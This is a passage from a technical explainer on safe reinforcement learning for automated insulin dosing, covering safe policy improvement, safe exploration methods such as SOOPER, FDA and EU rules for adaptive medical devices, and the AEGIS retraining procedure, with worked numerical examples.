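A program can also learn from many people first and then adjust to one, which is useful at the start, when there is little personal data. Suppose correction factors in the population average 50, with a standard deviation of 15, and a new user's first two weeks give an estimate of 67, with a standard error of 15. The two sources are equally precise, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 58.5. If more data halve the standard error and the personal estimate stays at 67, it gets four fifths of the weight and the result is about 64.

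This protects most people from noisy early estimates but is riskier for unusual patients. For someone whose true factor is 112, the highest among Fox and colleagues' virtual patients, the halfway estimate is 81. The dose calculated to bring this person's glucose from 300 mg/dL to 120 is then 2.2 units, which would actually lower it to about 50.

Methods of adjusting a policy differ in how much exploration they require. Beolet and colleagues used existing records to adapt their policy to individual pump users. Fox and colleagues let their learner try doses on each new virtual patient, as did Zhu and colleagues.

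### Safe policy improvement

Under *safe policy improvement*, a new policy replaces the current one only if there is strong evidence that it is at least as good. A simple acceptance rule is:

accept if D − z · s / √n ≥ 0

Here D is the average estimated gain in return per day, s is the standard deviation of the daily gains, and n is the number of days. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The left side is a lower bound on the true gain. The days should not include any that the new policy was trained on.

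Suppose the estimated gain is 20 points a day, with a standard deviation of 150. After 100 days the lower bound on the gain is 20 − 1.645 × 15 = −4.7, so the old policy stays. After 225 days the bound is 20 − 1.645 × 10 = 3.6, so the new policy replaces the old one. The change becomes acceptable at 153 days, when the bound first exceeds zero. If the gain is estimated by off-policy evaluation and the effective sample size is a tenth of the number of days, this takes about 1,530 days.

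Frequent updates make errors more likely. With a 5% risk at each decision, a program that considers a new policy every month could have up to a 46% chance of accepting at least one worse policy in a year. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% raises z to about 2.64 and the data requirement to 392 days, more than a year of data for a monthly decision.

The rule also compares the new policy only with the old one, which is a weak standard after a patient has changed. If weight loss has raised time below range from 2% to 8%, a new policy that lowers it to 7% may pass although it is still unsafe. An update therefore also needs to meet an absolute safety limit. Using records from before the weight loss would add to the problem by making the old doses look better than they now are.

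Another version of safe policy improvement works dose by dose. Wherever a dose has too few records, the new policy must give it exactly as often as the old one did, and it may choose freely among the other doses. Suppose the old policy varied its dose at 300 mg/dL, there are 200 records from after the weight loss, and the minimum is 20 records per dose:

| Dose | Records | Old share | Glucose afterwards | New share |
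|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 units | 160 | 80% | 60 mg/dL | 0% |
| 2.7 units | 30 | 15% | 120 mg/dL | 95% |
| 1.8 units | 10 | 5% | 180 mg/dL | 5% |

The new policy moves almost entirely to the right dose. But it would keep a rare dose even if that dose were dangerous. If the 10 records were of 5.4 units, the new policy would still give a potentially fatal dose 5% of the time. A variant lets the share of a rare dose fall but never rise. Neither version can improve a policy that always gives the same dose.

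### Why performance can drop when online learning begins

The approach with the most exploration lets a policy trained offline keep learning online from the new doses it chooses. Training first on records or a simulator avoids the worst early mistakes, but performance can still drop at first because the offline estimates were only good enough to choose among recorded doses.

In the earlier example with glucose at 220 mg/dL, conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimated the value of two units at −370 (the true value was −300) and could leave the estimate for four units, a potentially fatal dose, at about −380. Offline, that ten-point gap is enough for the policy to choose two units every time. Online, a single bad outcome can reverse the order. If a two-unit dose happens to bring a return of −480 and the learning rate is 0.1, its estimate becomes 0.9 × (−370) + 0.1 × (−480) = −381, and the policy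 switches to four units.

Underrating the good dose also makes mediocre doses look better by comparison. Suppose 2.5 units has a true value of −340. Once the learner has tried that dose often enough to estimate its value accurately, it will choose 2.5 units over two, because −340 is better than its estimate of −370 for two units. It then gives the worse dose even though its estimate for that dose is correct.

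Continuing to train on the old records helps because, without CQL's penalty, they pull the estimate for two units back towards −300. Limiting how far each update can change the dose also helps, and a shield may block the four units. But if the patient has changed, the old records pull the estimates towards the wrong values.

### Exploring with a policy to fall back on

Recent theoretical work tries to make online learning safe from the first step. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy trained on past data or in a simulator. Before each action, it checks whether

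cost so far + γᵗ · predicted future cost < d

The prediction assumes that the learner takes the proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. It includes a penalty for uncertainty. Here γ is the discount factor, t is the number of steps already taken, and d is the safety budget. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER uses the cautious policy instead.

Suppose the budget is 100 and the cost so far is 60. An action with a discounted predicted cost of 30 brings the total to 90, so it is allowed. Another action has a predicted cost of 45, including 25 added for uncertainty. This brings the total to 105, so the cautious policy takes over. If more data reduce the amount added for uncertainty to 15, the total falls to 95 and the second action is allowed. The learner can therefore try a gradually wider range of actions. It practises them in a learned model, where each run ends if the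 cautious policy takes over, so it learns to avoid relying on that policy when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the safety limit in every round of learning. The proof assumes that:

- the cautious policy is safe under every model that fits the initial knowledge
- random variation follows a bell curve
- the learner's stated uncertainty covers its actual errors
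- known limits apply to how sharply and irregularly the system can respond

SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on two standard sets of simulated control tasks. The team also tested it on physical hardware, but none of the tests was clinical.

Weight loss would violate the first and third assumptions. The old policy would no longer be a safe fallback, and a model trained on months of outdated records would make wrong predictions with high confidence. The safety limit also applies to an expected total that gives later harm less weight. With a decision every five minutes and a discount factor of 0.99, a low at the end of the first day counts about 6% as much as the same low at the start.

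In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) study how to adapt safely to a new task after training on many simulated ones. Their method learns a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any task likely to occur, and one policy that is safe on all of them. On a new task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the amount of real experience needed depends on how varied the tasks are, not on the number of possible states and actions, and that no method can do substantially better in the hardest cases.

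The main assumption is that one policy can be safe, with some margin, for every task. This is hard to meet for insulin because both too much and too little do harm. Fox and colleagues' most resistant virtual patient needs about 69 units a day under the 1,800 rule, and the most sensitive needs about 16. No fixed dose suits both, though a policy that adjusts the dose to glucose levels might.

The definition of safety also allows considerable risk. A mixture picks one policy at random for the whole run, and only its average score has to meet the limit. Suppose a score of zero or more counts as safe, the safe policy scores 0.2 and a candidate scores −0.6. Using the candidate a quarter of the time gives 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0, so the mixture counts as safe even though one run in four uses a policy that breaks the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a gridworld, a simple simulated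 maze, and mention healthcare only as a possible application.

### What US regulators allow

Most medical AI avoids these problems by not learning after launch. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the algorithm once a device is on the market. A locked algorithm can still adapt in a limited way; for example, a fixed formula could recalculate the correction factor each week from the insulin a person has used.

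A US manufacturer normally needs a new authorization to make a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception called a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version of these nonbinding recommendations in August 2025.

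The 2024 text covers automatic changes by the software, also called continuous learning, and changes tailored to one hospital or patient. The law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describes the same categories in the 2025 version. But the FDA wants changes to be specific and testable, and suggests setting limits on automatic updates. For example, a plan for an insulin pump might let the program move a user's correction factor between 40 and 70 after checking recent readings. That plan would allow the rise to 67 after weight loss but not a rise to 75.

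One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer may retrain it for a group of patients who were rare in the original data, then test it against preset limits on outcomes and adverse events. If the manufacturer has to judge correct answers by a different standard than the plan specified, it needs a new authorization, even though the plan included the retraining.

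In another example, the FDA compares a retrained patient monitor with the original device rather than the latest version. If each update were compared with the latest version and allowed to be one percentage point worse, ten updates could make the monitor ten points worse without any of them failing the test.

Most manufacturers have not used these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* covers a research letter that examined plans from 2023 to 2025 and described the low use as a "missed opportunity". A locked device can also get worse without anyone having to report it. Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual decline in performance does not count as an adverse event in the FDA's reporting system.

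### Rules for automated insulin dosing

Algorithms that calculate insulin doses and send them to a pump have their own US regulatory category. In December 2019, FDA placed them in class II, the middle risk class, with additional requirements called special controls. These include clinical data that represent the intended users and a plan for keeping treatment safe if the devices lose contact with each other. The controls apply to every algorithm in the category, with no separate requirements for those that learn.

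The Omnipod 5 algorithm, which FDA (2025) cleared in this category, shows how such a plan works. If it receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics. Users can also turn on a temporary setting that reduces insulin during exercise or at other times when they are more sensitive to insulin.

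But a preprogrammed fallback dose can also become outdated. If half of the person's original 36 units was basal insulin, the rate was 0.75 units an hour. After the weight loss, the right rate is about 0.56. Over eight hours, the old rate delivers 1.5 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. The fallback therefore has to be updated along with the learned policy.

### European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation is the main law for such products. It requires an assessment before sale, continuing clinical evaluation, and surveillance after launch. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must also comply with the AI Act, which adds its own duties. According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site, the AI Act's duties include monitoring under Article 72, subject to transition periods.

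Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not require a new conformity assessment. This resembles the US plan, but Afdideh and colleagues warn that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent route for medical devices. It is also unclear what counts as a "substantial modification" that requires reassessment. A manufacturer could therefore have an authorized plan for weekly updates in the United States and still be unsure whether it may make the same updates in the EU.

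### AEGIS

Afdideh and colleagues try to turn such rules into a working procedure called AEGIS. It retrains a model as new data arrive, then approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It separately determines whether to raise an alarm about the version already in use.

It keeps three sets of data. A fixed "golden" set, which the model never trains on, is used to test every version. The newest batch shows whether patients have changed and is then added to the growing training set.

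The main test used a conventional model that detects sepsis from intensive-care records. The first six versions used data from a single hospital, and AEGIS approved them all. The researchers then altered the data to trigger each possible decision. *Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects:

| Version | Change to the data | Sensitivity | New version | Alarm about old version |
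|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Approved with monitoring | No |
| 7 | Other hospital's data mixed into training | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | Approved | Yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | Approved | No |
| 10 | Corrupted labels and values | 42.8% | Rejected | Yes |

Version 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the original model's, more than the 1.5-point limit. Yet AEGIS approved version 8, which was slightly worse. In Afdideh and colleagues' comparison, a simpler set of rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent version 8 to review as well. AEGIS also approved version 9, which wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The procedure follows its rules, but these results show that the rules need to be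 chosen carefully.

A more realistic test was whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, its drift score was always higher for the second hospital but never crossed the preset threshold. The score crossed the threshold in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500, with no false alarms. In a second application, outlining brain tumors on scans, AEGIS approved five of twelve retrained models. It rejected the last five because they did worse than the version already released, even though they exceeded the minimum standard.

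AEGIS would be much harder to use for a dosing policy. A sepsis model can be scored on a fixed set of patients because researchers know who had sepsis. A dosing policy has no known correct answers to score against, so researchers would have to rely on off-policy evaluation. The drift score also detects changes in the inputs, such as older patients or higher glucose, but not changes in how patients respond to treatment. Weight loss mainly changes that response. One pump user also cannot supply a batch of 500 patients.

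### Whether a device may explore on its own

These US and EU rules neither expressly permit nor expressly forbid a device to explore on its own. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates does not mean it would allow exploration, because a pump can update its policy using only the doses it would have given anyway. A manufacturer would presumably have to justify any exploratory doses as safe and effective treatment when it first applied for authorization.

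For now, the clearer route is a research study like the one in which Gao and colleagues tried random brain stimulation under an FDA exemption. A manufacturer that wanted a pump to keep exploring after launch would have the best chance if the pump varied basal insulin only very slightly and a trial had already tested the whole permitted range.
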